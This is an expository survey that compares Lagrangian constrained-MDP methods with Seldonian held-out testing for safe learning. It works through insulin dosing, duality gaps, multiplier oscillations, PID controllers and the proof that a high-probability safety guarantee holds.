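# High-probability guarantees compared with Lagrangian and constrained-MDP methods for safe learning

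## What it means for a learned system to satisfy a safety constraint

Safe learning is the study of machine learning systems that must do a task well while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. The harm may be a collision, an unfair loan decision or a dangerous dose of a drug. One family of methods builds on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), which model sequential decisions where the goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected harm within a limit. These methods use Lagrange multipliers to penalize harm during training. Another family, which includes the Seldonian algorithms, returns a model only when held-out data show, with a stated confidence, that the model will stay within the limit on new data. Researchers in both families write that their systems "satisfy the constraint", but they often mean different things by it.

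### A concrete case: insulin doses

A device called a bolus calculator works out how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before eating. Too little leaves blood sugar high, and too much causes hypoglycaemia, dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. The right dose differs from person to person, so a calculator that learns from one person's records could do better than a general formula. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, used this problem as a test case, with a simulator of human metabolism in place of patients. They required that a new dosing rule not make low blood sugar more common than under the old rule. A standard learning algorithm often broke this requirement, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

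The case contains all the parts of a constrained learning problem. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each situation; here the situation is a coming meal and the action is a dose. The *reward* measures how well the policy does its job, in this case how close blood sugar stays to the ideal level. The *cost* measures how much unwanted behaviour an outcome contains, here the amount of low blood sugar in one day, with extra weight on the dangerous lows. The *limit* d, also called the budget, is the largest cost the user accepts. In the insulin case it is the average daily cost under the old rule. The *constraint function* g puts cost and limit together:

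g(θ) = E[C(θ, Z)] − d

Here θ is a policy or any other model, Z is a random outcome such as one day of meals and blood sugar readings, C is the cost, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The model is acceptable exactly when g(θ) is at most zero.

No doctor can compute g for a given dosing rule, because that would take complete knowledge of the patient's metabolism. According to the UMass website *AI Safety*, the user only has to recognise harm after the fact, for example by marking blood sugar traces that dip too low. If each bad outcome has a cost of 1 and every other outcome a cost of 0, the average cost is the rate of harm. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) recommends costs of this kind because they make the limit easy to choose. In one of its video-game tasks, a character has to stay off forbidden ground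 99% of the time. With other costs the right limit is hard to guess, and the paper cites researchers who first had to run an unconstrained algorithm to find out what costs were typical.

The same notation covers quite different ideas of harm. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common kinds of constraint and writes each as a function g of the policy that must be at most zero. The function may be the expected total cost minus a limit, as above, or the probability of ever entering an unsafe state minus a limit, which makes it a chance constraint. Choosing g defines what an acceptable model is, but not how to tell whether a particular learned model is acceptable.

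### Four claims under one name

Suppose an algorithm a receives a data set D of n outcomes Z₁, …, Zₙ and returns the model a(D). For methods that train in rounds, θₖ is the model after round k. Someone who reports that the constraint holds may then be making any of these claims:

| Claim | Formula | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| On the training data | (1/n) Σᵢ C(a(D), Zᵢ) − d ≤ 0 | Nothing, once D is in hand |
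| In expectation | g(θ) = E[C(θ, Z)] − d ≤ 0 | The outcome Z; the model θ is fixed |
| Asymptotically | max(0, g(θₖ)) → 0 as k → ∞ | Nothing if the true costs are known; otherwise the samples drawn during training |
| With probability 1 − δ on new data | Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ | The data set D, and through it the model a(D) |

The claim that a model satisfies a constraint **on the training data** is the easiest to check, since it only takes counting, but it is also the weakest. Training fits the model to the sample, and Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) warn in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* to expect slight violations on fresh data from the same source. With small samples, the violations can be large. Thomas and colleagues describe how a model can show no discrimination on the data at hand and still discriminate heavily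 on new cases.

The usual CMDP constraint must hold **in expectation**. It limits the true average, so it applies to new outcomes, but individual outcomes can still vary widely. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example. At each step the agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right and stop. Under a limit of c on expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c), and its expected damage is exactly c. For c = 5 that probability is 5/6. The policy meets the limit, yet about a third of its episodes end with more than 5 units of damage, and about one in fifteen with 15 or more.

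A second difficulty with claims about expected cost is that nobody observes the expectation. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge both difficulties in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their constraint limits the expected total cost but not the cost of each run, and in experiments they can only estimate the expected total from a finite number of runs. A researcher who claims that a learned policy meets the limit in expectation therefore still has to justify that claim.

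**Asymptotically.** Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty for harm each round, and much of their theory describes where this process ends up. The formula in the table is the strong version, in which the current policy's violation shrinks to zero. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this last-iterate convergence in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. Many earlier results cover only the average over rounds. Suppose the limit is 10% and training alternates between policies with harm rates of 5% and 15%. The average is 10% and the summed violation is zero, although every second policy breaks the limit. Müller and colleagues trace such cancellations to oscillations in the training method, and they also found them in their own experiments.

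An average guarantee is still useful if the user deploys a mixture, drawing one of the past policies at random. But Tran, Huynh and colleagues argue in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) that people deploy a single policy in practice. They prove last-iterate guarantees for problems with very many states and also improve the bound on training time. In the simplest setting, a small problem where the learner can list every state, they reduce the bound on the number of episodes needed for an error ε from order ε⁻¹⁴ to ε⁻⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error now multiplies the bound by 64, instead of by more than 16,000.

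Two cautions apply to any asymptotic result. First, Vignola and colleagues note that many CMDP algorithms are safe only once they have converged and may break the limit before then, which matters if the learning happens on a real robot. Second, if the data set is fixed, convergence ensures only that the model meets the limit on that data set, which is the training-data claim again. The result covers the true g only when the learner knows the environment or keeps collecting fresh experience from it.

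Thomas and colleagues require that a learning algorithm have probability at most δ of returning a model that behaves unacceptably on new data. The user chooses δ, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The probability is taken over the data sets the algorithm might receive, so the condition applies to the algorithm rather than to any single model. Lam and Qian (2019) state the same condition for operations research problems in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*. Thomas and colleagues explain that an algorithm required to be certain could never return a model, because no finite data set rules out harm completely.

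"New data" in this claim means data from the same source as the old data. A guarantee about last year's patients does not hold for a different population without further assumptions.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

A constraint of the fourth kind often contains two probabilities, which readers tend to treat as one. In the supplement to their paper, Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies tumours as benign or malignant. The user defines g so that the network is acceptable if it calls a malignant tumour benign with probability at most 0.1%. The user also picks δ, say 5%.

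The 0.1% is the probability, over patients, that a fixed network misses a cancer, while the 5% is a probability over training sets. If 1,000 hospitals each draw their own data from the same population and run the same algorithm, on average no more than 50 should end up with a network that misses more than 0.1% of cancers. At the other hospitals, a patient with a malignant tumour still faces a risk of up to one in a thousand that the network will miss it. δ doesn't limit the miss rate at the 50 hospitals, which might be 0.11% or 11%.

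Thomas and colleagues stress that a given model is either acceptable or not. Once a hospital has its network, the probability that it is acceptable is therefore 0 or 1, though nobody knows which. "This network is safe with 95% probability" is a loose way of saying that the network came from a procedure that fails at most 5% of the time. Statisticians read confidence intervals the same way.

Tightening the limit on a rare harm takes much more test data than raising the confidence. Suppose the hospital tests a finished network on malignant tumours it was not trained on, and the network misses none of them. Supporting the 0.1% limit at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tumours. Raising the confidence to 99% increases that to about 4,600, while tightening the limit to 0.01% at 95% confidence increases it to about 30,000.

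Vignola and colleagues separate the two layers in reinforcement learning too. The inner statement is a limit on expected cost, averaged over starting states and noise. The outer statement is that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, every policy the algorithm tries meets that limit.

### A limit of 10% and 1,000 samples

An example shows how far the training-data claim can differ from the high-probability claim. Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 10% and the optimiser has 1,000 samples. In most problems less harm means less reward, so the best acceptable model has a harm rate right at the limit. Training makes the same tradeoff on the samples, so it returns a model that causes harm in exactly 100 of the 1,000 cases.

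The sample rate is only an estimate of the true rate. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling noise, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or about 0.95 percentage points. To see what the noise does, picture a model with a single dial that trades harm for reward, and consider the setting whose true harm rate is 10%. In about half of all possible training sets this setting looks better than it is, with a sample rate of perhaps 9.2%. The optimiser then sees room to spare and turns the dial up until the sample rate reaches 10%, by which time the true rate is near 10.8%. In the other half the setting looks worse than it is, and training stops early on a model that is stricter than necessary. So the true rate exceeds the limit in roughly half of all training sets. In about one in six it exceeds 10.9%.

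More data makes violations smaller but not less frequent. With 100,000 samples the standard error falls to about 0.095 points, but the model still exceeds the limit about half the time. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove the general result that when training enforces the constraint only on the sample, the probability that the model breaks the true constraint approaches one half as the data grow. Their proof assumes smooth functions, a unique best solution and a binding constraint. The problem disappears if the best model would stay well under the limit anyway, but Lam and Qian observe that one does not know this in advance.

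The same thing happens with real data. Xue and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from census-type records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, while limiting the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than that. Over 100 repetitions, the classifiers that met the limit in training exceeded it on test data about half the time.

A safety margin can address this problem. In the example above, an optimiser that targets a sample rate of about 8.5% would keep the true rate below 10% in roughly 95% of training sets. But margins reduce performance. When Xue and colleagues tightened the constraint enough to reach 95% satisfaction on the income data, the error rate rose by about 2%.

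The calculation with a single dial also leaves out a selection effect that can make failure more likely. An optimiser usually compares many models on the same data and favours those that happen to look safe there. Suppose 20 models each have a true harm rate of 11%, which is unacceptable. Each has about a one in six chance of showing 10% or less in a sample of 1,000. If the 20 results were independent, the chance that at least one model passed would be about 97%. More generally, Thomas and colleagues note that if an algorithm tests every candidate at confidence 1 − δ on the same data and may return any that passes, its failure probability can grow to δ times the number of candidates. The limit of one half that Xue and colleagues derive accounts for this selection, but only for a fixed number of parameters and ever more data, so it may be too optimistic for a flexible model with few samples.

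### Three yardsticks

Methods that aim at different claims are hard to compare on a single score, so the comparison needs three yardsticks.

- **Performance** is the reward or accuracy of the models a method returns.
- **Sample cost** is the amount of data a method needs before it returns a useful model.
- **Strength of assurance** is which of the four claims a method supports, at what δ and under what assumptions. In experiments it shows up as the *failure rate*, the share of repeated runs in which the method returns a model that breaks the constraint.

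When Thomas and colleagues compared algorithms that predict students' grades under fairness constraints, they plotted accuracy, failure rate, and how often an algorithm returned a solution, each against the amount of training data. All three measures are necessary because an algorithm can easily do well on any one alone. An algorithm that always returns "no solution found" never breaks a constraint, and one that ignores the constraint can have excellent accuracy from very little data.

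## The case for limiting expected cost with a Lagrange multiplier

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error. To make the agent respect a safety limit, researchers usually penalize it for every unit of cost. The penalty per unit is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which an automatic rule raises when the cost is above the limit and lowers when it is below. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominate safe reinforcement learning for agents that do not build a model of their environment.

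### From a limit to a price

The standard reference on CMDPs is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. At each step t the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and incurs a cost c(s, a). It then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The task is to find the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

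The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Some papers omit γ and use episodes of a fixed length H. The constraint function from the previous section is g(π) = J_C(π) − d.

Limiting expected cost makes the problem qualitatively harder. Without the limit, some best policy always takes one fixed action in each state, and a computer can find that policy by working backwards from the last step. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that both of these facts can fail under a constraint. The best policy may have to choose actions at random, and working backwards can fail because whether the agent can take a risk in one state without exceeding the limit depends on the costs it incurs elsewhere.

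For small problems, linear programming is an exact alternative. Its unknowns are the frequencies with which the policy visits each state and takes each action there, and both reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. But the program grows quickly. One algorithm that Efroni and colleagues analyse, for an environment the agent does not know in advance, has on the order of S²AH unknowns, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion unknowns.

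The Lagrangian approach avoids the large program by moving the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy. Maximising L is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. The algorithm alternates between the policy and the price:

1. Hold λ fixed and train the policy on the reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost J_C.
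3. Replace λ by max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size, and return to step 1.

This is dual ascent. A *dual* method trains the policy to completion in step 1, which is slow. Most practical algorithms are *primal-dual* methods, which improve the policy only slightly before adjusting the multiplier again.

### The right price in a two-action example

Suppose an agent makes a single choice per episode. The safe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, the risky action has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.25. A policy is then just a probability p of taking the risky action. Its expected reward is 1 + 2p and its expected cost is p, so the best acceptable policy takes the risk a quarter of the time and earns 1.5 on average. The Lagrangian is

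L(p, λ) = 1 + 2p − λ(p − 0.25) = 1 + 0.25λ + (2 − λ)p

The risky action earns 2 more units of reward but incurs a penalty of λ. The learner always takes the risk if λ is below 2 and never does if λ is above 2. At λ = 2, every p is equally good because each gives L = 1.5. This value of λ is also the exchange rate between safety and reward, so if the user raised the limit by 0.01, the best policy would earn 0.02 more.

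Let D(λ) be the largest value of L that any policy reaches with multiplier λ. D(λ) is never below the reward of the best acceptable policy, because a policy that stays within the limit has J_C − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. In the example, D(λ) is 3 − 0.75λ for λ up to 2 and 1 + 0.25λ for larger λ. Its minimum is 1.5, at λ = 2. The best acceptable policy also has a reward of 1.5, so the difference between the two, called the *duality gap*, is zero.

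The gap is positive in some constrained problems. If the agent had to commit to one action permanently, its best choice within the limit would be the safe action, with a reward of 1, but the lowest value of D would still be 1.5. The gap would be 0.5, and no value of the multiplier would lead to a policy that earns 1.5 within the limit.

### Why the gap is zero for CMDPs

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. The second requirement is called Slater's condition, and the feasibility margin ζ measures how much room there is. In the example, ζ is 0.25 because the safe action has zero cost.

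The result is surprising because expected reward and cost are complicated, non-convex functions of the policy, and such functions normally leave a duality gap. The proof avoids this problem by using the same frequencies as the linear program. Each policy has a table of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, and any weighted average of two policies' tables is also the table of some policy. Expected reward and cost are sums over the table, so they average in the same way. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which together with Slater's condition implies that the gap is zero. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multipliers.

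The theorem covers all conceivable policies, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the network can come within ε of any policy. For one constraint, the lowest value of D falls short of the best acceptable reward by at most

(B₀ + λ′B) ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ bounds the reward, B bounds rewards and costs together, and λ′ is the right price for a slightly tighter limit. With both bounds at 1, λ′ = 2, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 0.3, in a problem where the total reward can be as high as 100.

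They tested the theory on a grid with two bridges. The shorter path to the goal crossed an unsafe bridge, and the constraint required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. When the algorithm found the best policy exactly for each value of the multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When it made only one small policy improvement per round, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. Coarser policies, which had to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, left a larger gap, and with the coarsest the agent never learned the task.

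Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the theorem. Many networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of the agent's next action, so they cannot approximate every policy. The convergence proof assumes that the learning algorithm gets near the best policy for every value of the multiplier, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which the duality gap reappears because the policy must perform well in the worst of several possible environments.

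### What the method offers in practice

The most obvious benefit is that nobody has to set the penalty by hand. Without a constraint, a user who wants less harm has to guess what multiple of the cost to subtract from the reward. Paternain and colleagues write that tuning such weights "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself", because a weight has no simple relation to the behaviour it produces. A limit on expected cost is easier to choose because it refers to the behaviour directly.

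In a EurIPS workshop paper, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much work the automatic rule saves. They trained a simulated robot on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. To find the best fixed Lagrange multiplier for Goal1, in which the robot has to reach a target, they tried 25 values and averaged ten training runs for each. The best value differed from task to task, with no pattern that would help a user guess it. The automatic rule performed as well as the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and led to higher reward on the other two.

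However, OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software toolkit, warns that the rule's results are sensitive to the starting value of λ and to its learning rate. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break the constraint. The units of reward also matter. Multiplying all rewards in the two-action example by ten raises the right value of λ from 2 to 20, and with the same step size the multiplier needs about ten times as many rounds to get there.

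The Lagrangian method can also use all the data for training. A method that tests its model before release has to hold some back, which hurts most when data are scarce. Any algorithm that can maximise a reward can maximise r − λc, including those that train large neural networks. OmniSafe offers Lagrangian versions of six standard algorithms, and for two of them the documentation describes the change as just two added steps. Researchers have since applied the same method to language models, under the name Safe RLHF.

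The method also always returns a policy, so a user who stops training at any point has something to deploy, and more training may improve it. The outcome is informative even when no policy can meet the limit, because the multiplier keeps growing and training becomes a search for the policy with the lowest cost.

These benefits matter most when the agent learns in a simulator, where constraint violations harm nobody and the user can estimate the finished policy's cost from as many fresh runs as necessary. The case is weaker when the agent learns in the real world, because the Lagrangian method often violates the constraints during training, as *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes.

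### Swings and the cancellation of errors

The two-action example shows where these violations come from. Start with a price of 0.1 and a step size of 0.8. In every round the learner finds the best policy for the current price. While the price is below 2 it always takes the risk, its cost exceeds the limit by 0.75, and the price rises by 0.6. After three rounds the price is 1.9, and a cycle begins:

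| Round | Price λ | Action | Reward | Cost | Cost − limit | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | Risky | 3 | 1 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 | Safe | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.3 | Safe | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | Safe | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 |

In round 8 the multiplier returns to 1.9 and the cycle repeats. Averaged over the cycle, the agent earns exactly the best acceptable reward at exactly the permitted cost, but no single policy in the cycle does so. One far exceeds the limit, and the other three are so cautious that they give up reward. A smaller step size would narrow the multiplier's swings, but the policy would still switch between always taking the risky action and never taking it.

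Even the exact multiplier, λ = 2, would not determine which policy the learner chooses, because at that value it is indifferent between all policies. This also limits the usefulness of the convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues, which concerns D(λ) and not the cost of the current policy. At λ = 1.9, D is 1.575, within 5% of the optimum, but the policy incurs four times the permitted cost.

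The signed violations sum to zero over each cycle, as they did for the alternating policies in the previous section. Efroni and colleagues call this a "cancellation of errors". In the sum of positive parts, rounds below the limit don't offset rounds above it. That sum keeps growing by an average of 0.1875 per round, reaching about 1,875 after 10,000 rounds.

Efroni and colleagues studied agents learning an unknown CMDP over K episodes. For two algorithms based on linear programming, they proved that the sum of positive parts grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. For two Lagrangian algorithms, they proved the same bound only for the signed sum. They believe this difference reflects how the underlying optimisation methods converge, and is not just a weakness of their proofs. Whether a Lagrangian method could do better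 remained open.

Deploying a random mixture of the past policies, as described in the previous section, meets the limit here because the mixture takes a risky action a quarter of the time. With neural networks, this requires storing many networks and switching between them, because averaging their weights does not average their behaviour.

### Lagrangian methods without the cancellation

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a first answer to the open question. They replaced the Lagrangian with an *augmented* Lagrangian, in which the price of an extra unit of cost rises with the amount of cost. At price λ, the learner now maximises

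J_R(π) − (1/2η) · max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))²

In the two-action example, the best response to this objective is p = 0.25 + (2 − λ)/η, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. With λ = 1.9 and the same step size as before, the learner takes the risk 37.5% of the time instead of always. The multiplier then moves to 2.0, the learner takes the risk exactly 25% of the time, and neither changes after that.

The 2023 algorithm limits the sum of positive parts to order √K, the same as linear programming. But the user has to supply a policy that is already safe and know how far below the limit it stays. The algorithm runs this policy for a while to gather data before it begins to explore. Because of the squared term, each round is also no longer an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A year later, the same group wrote that this algorithm lacked the desired computational efficiency.

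In the second paper, Müller and colleagues kept the primal-dual updates, which take little compute, but added a bonus with weight τ for policies that keep some randomness and let the multiplier decay slightly in each round. The bonus makes the learner respond gradually to the multiplier instead of jumping from always taking the risk to never taking it. Both changes also shift where training settles. In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, the learner would end up taking the risk about 45% of the time, far over the limit of 25%. With τ = 0.01, it would be 27%. So τ has to be small, but then training converges slowly.

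Müller and colleagues proved that the total amount by which policies exceed the limit over K episodes, counting only the episodes that exceed it, grows no faster than K to the power 0.93. This was the first such result for an efficient primal-dual method. It implies that the share of episodes in which the policy exceeds the limit by at least a given amount goes to zero as K grows. But the bound is loose. If that amount is 0.05, and we ignore constants and logarithms, a bound of order √K would allow at most 20,000 such episodes in a million, or 2%. With the power 0.93, K has to exceed 10¹⁸ before the bound limits the number of such episodes to fewer than K.

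The method did much better in simulation than in theory. Müller and colleagues generated small random CMDPs with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflicted. The plain primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit throughout the run, and changing its learning rate affected the speed of its oscillations but not their size. The modified algorithm's oscillations died down, but only with settings the group had tuned by experiment, because the theorem's settings would have needed very many episodes to show a benefit.

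*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) closed the gap to √K. Its algorithm sets the multiplier to zero when an optimistic estimate of the cost is within the limit, and otherwise to (L + 1)/ζ, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ζ is the feasibility margin. In the two-action example, the larger value would be 8. The policy does not jump with the multiplier, because the algorithm updates the policy with a method designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes. However, the user has to know ζ in advance, and if ζ is small, the multiplier's nonzero value becomes very large.

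More recently, *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) combined similar regularisation with a safety margin that starts wide and shrinks during training. The aim is to keep the sum of positive parts nearly constant as the number of episodes grows. Results like these are still the exception. In September 2026, Tran and colleagues wrote that most guarantees for primal-dual methods do not cover the final policy.

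None of these algorithms is safe in every episode. Müller and colleagues argue that safety in every episode would require further assumptions, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot tell that an action is unsafe before trying it.

### How closely simulated robots keep to the limit

The proofs by Efroni, Müller, Stradi and their colleagues apply to problems small enough for the algorithm to keep a count for every state. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so for robots the evidence comes from experiments. Many of these use Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released in 2019, or its successor Safety Gymnasium. According to Spoor and colleagues, the main finding of the 2019 study was that simple Lagrangian methods were competitive with other safe learning algorithms.

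One of the main rivals to Lagrangian methods was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. As *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) explains, CPO solves for the constraint analytically within each policy update, instead of adjusting a Lagrange multiplier over many rounds. With exact cost estimates, it would raise the share of risky actions in the two-action example to 25% and stop. With neural networks and noisy estimates, it has done less well. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark that covers several types of robot, ranks Lagrangian methods first for safety and CPO-based methods second. The CPO-based methods tended to keep reward high at the expense of safety, particularly in complex tasks, while Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task at all with robot arms.

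The swings also appear with neural networks. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explained them using control engineering. The usual rule for updating the multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier therefore keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast, and is too high by the time the cost reaches the limit. They added a term for the size of the current violation and another for how quickly the cost is rising, as in the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers common in industry. They reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time.

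Spoor and colleagues tested both rules over long training runs, with six runs per task. They counted how often the cost exceeded the limit after the agent first reached it. Their version of the PID rule left out the term for rising cost.

| Task | Usual rule: time over limit | Usual rule: best return | PID rule: time over limit | PID rule: best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 46.99 | 17.3% | 47.82 |
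| Goal1 | 47.3% | 18.76 | limit never reached | none |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 5.23 | 26.6% | 4.17 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 3.04 | 2.2% | 3.63 |

With the usual rule, the agent spent between a fifth and a half of the remaining training time over the limit. The PID rule cut that share sharply on two tasks, raised it slightly on Button1, and never brought the cost down to 25 on Goal1. These fractions don't measure how far over the limit the agent went, and a smooth multiplier did not always mean fewer violations. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the PID rule, with gains of 0.0001, compared with a step size of 0.035 for the usual rule, so some of the difference may come from the multiplier moving more slowly.

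Other evidence on PID control is mixed too. *Saute RL* (2022) compared methods on a task in which a simulated car must reach a goal. The average cost during training was 19.9 for an unconstrained learner, 16.7 for a standard Lagrangian method, 16.8 for CPO and 13.7 for the PID version. But across all its tasks, the paper found no significant difference between the PID and standard versions, even after much tuning.

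Two recent papers propose steadier controllers. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, which estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The usual rule and the PID rule are both special cases of this method. It reduced the swings in simulation, but nobody has yet tried it on a real robot. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) applies the augmented Lagrangian to policies that generate actions with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. Compared with the standard Lagrangian, it made both the multiplier and the policy more stable, and the agent came within the limit sooner. In a timing test on Safety Gym, training with the full method took 28.6 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for a standard Lagrangian method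 with a simpler policy.

Spoor and colleagues question whether fewer violations during training should be the goal. They say Lagrangian methods approach the best tradeoff in the long run but are not inherently safe. In their experiments, automatically updating the multiplier let the agent pursue reward first and then brought it back within the limit, which may be why this method beat the best fixed multiplier on two tasks. They suggest letting training oscillate and deploying the best policy it produces.

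That is reasonable in a simulator, but it brings back the selection effect from the previous section, because the user picks one of many policies using noisy estimates of their cost. To check whether the chosen policy meets the limit, the user has to measure its cost on new episodes.

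## The case for testing on held-out data before release

After training a policy with a Lagrange multiplier, a careful developer would measure its cost on new episodes before using it. Seldonian algorithms make this check part of the learning algorithm and return only models that pass it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a 2017 preprint by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, sets out the framework, and their 2019 paper describes it more fully.

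### A constraint on the algorithm

A standard learning problem asks for the model θ that maximises some objective f(θ), such as accuracy. The Seldonian problem asks for an algorithm:

maximise f(a) subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each constraint i

Here a stands for any learning algorithm, and f(a) measures the quality of the models that a tends to return. Each constraint has its own δᵢ. If two constraints must hold simultaneously with 95% probability, the user has to combine them into one function, for example the larger of g₁ and g₂.

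A probability constraint on a accounts for any luck the search exploits, because a(D) is the model the search returns. Thomas and colleagues also consider two ways of constraining the model itself, and reject both. The first requires that θ be acceptable with 95% probability, but for a fixed model that probability is 0 or 1, so the requirement adds nothing. The second allows any model that the data support with 95% confidence, which is subject to the selection effect described earlier.

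The formulation also shifts statistical work from the user to the designer, who has to show once that the algorithm meets the constraint for every g in some broad class. The user then supplies a particular g and a δ. Finding the algorithm that maximizes f under the constraints is generally intractable, so an algorithm counts as Seldonian if it meets the constraints, and the designer tries to make f large without having to maximize it.

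### Train on one part, test on the other

The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data D at random into D₁, with 20% of the samples, and D₂, with 80%.
2. Using only D₁, search for a candidate model θ_c that performs well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Using only D₂, compute an upper confidence bound U on g(θ_c).
4. If U is at most zero, return θ_c. Otherwise return "no solution found" (NSF).

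Most of the data go to the test, the reverse of common practice in machine learning. Of 1,250 samples, 250 go to training and 1,000 to the test.

A candidate that only just meets the limit on D₁ will usually fail the test on D₂, since the upper bound adds a margin to the measured cost. During candidate selection, the algorithm therefore predicts each model's test result by taking its average cost on D₁ and adding the margin that a test on D₂ would add. In the version that uses Student's t-test, Thomas and colleagues double this margin because they prefer an overly pessimistic prediction to returning NSF when the algorithm could have returned a safe model. With a limit of 10% and the sample sizes above, a model needs a harm rate of about 7.2% or less on the 250 training samples to count as likely to pass, although 8.5% would be enough in the test itself.

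Any model predicted to fail the test scores worse than every model predicted to pass, and the higher its predicted bound, the worse its score. The search therefore moves towards safer models until it finds some that are predicted to pass, and then looks for the best performer among them.

When D₁ is small, the search can still settle on a policy that looks excellent on D₁ and then fails. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, reduce this risk by mixing the new policy with the old one, which keeps the result close to the old policy. They choose the mixing proportion, α, by cross-validation on the training data. If α is 0.5, an action that the old policy takes 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70% in the mixture.

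### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs only one property of the bound. For any fixed model θ, the true value g(θ) must exceed the bound with probability at most δ:

Pr(g(θ) > U(θ, D₂)) ≤ δ

The rest takes four lines:

- The algorithm fails only if it returns something with g above zero. NSF never counts as a failure, because the framework defines g(NSF) ≤ 0.
- A failure therefore requires g(θ_c) > 0 and U(θ_c, D₂) ≤ 0, which together imply g(θ_c) > U(θ_c, D₂).
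- The candidate depends only on D₁, which is independent of D₂. Given D₁, θ_c is a fixed model, so this event has probability at most δ.
- The same is true for every possible D₁, and hence on average over all of them. So Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ δ.

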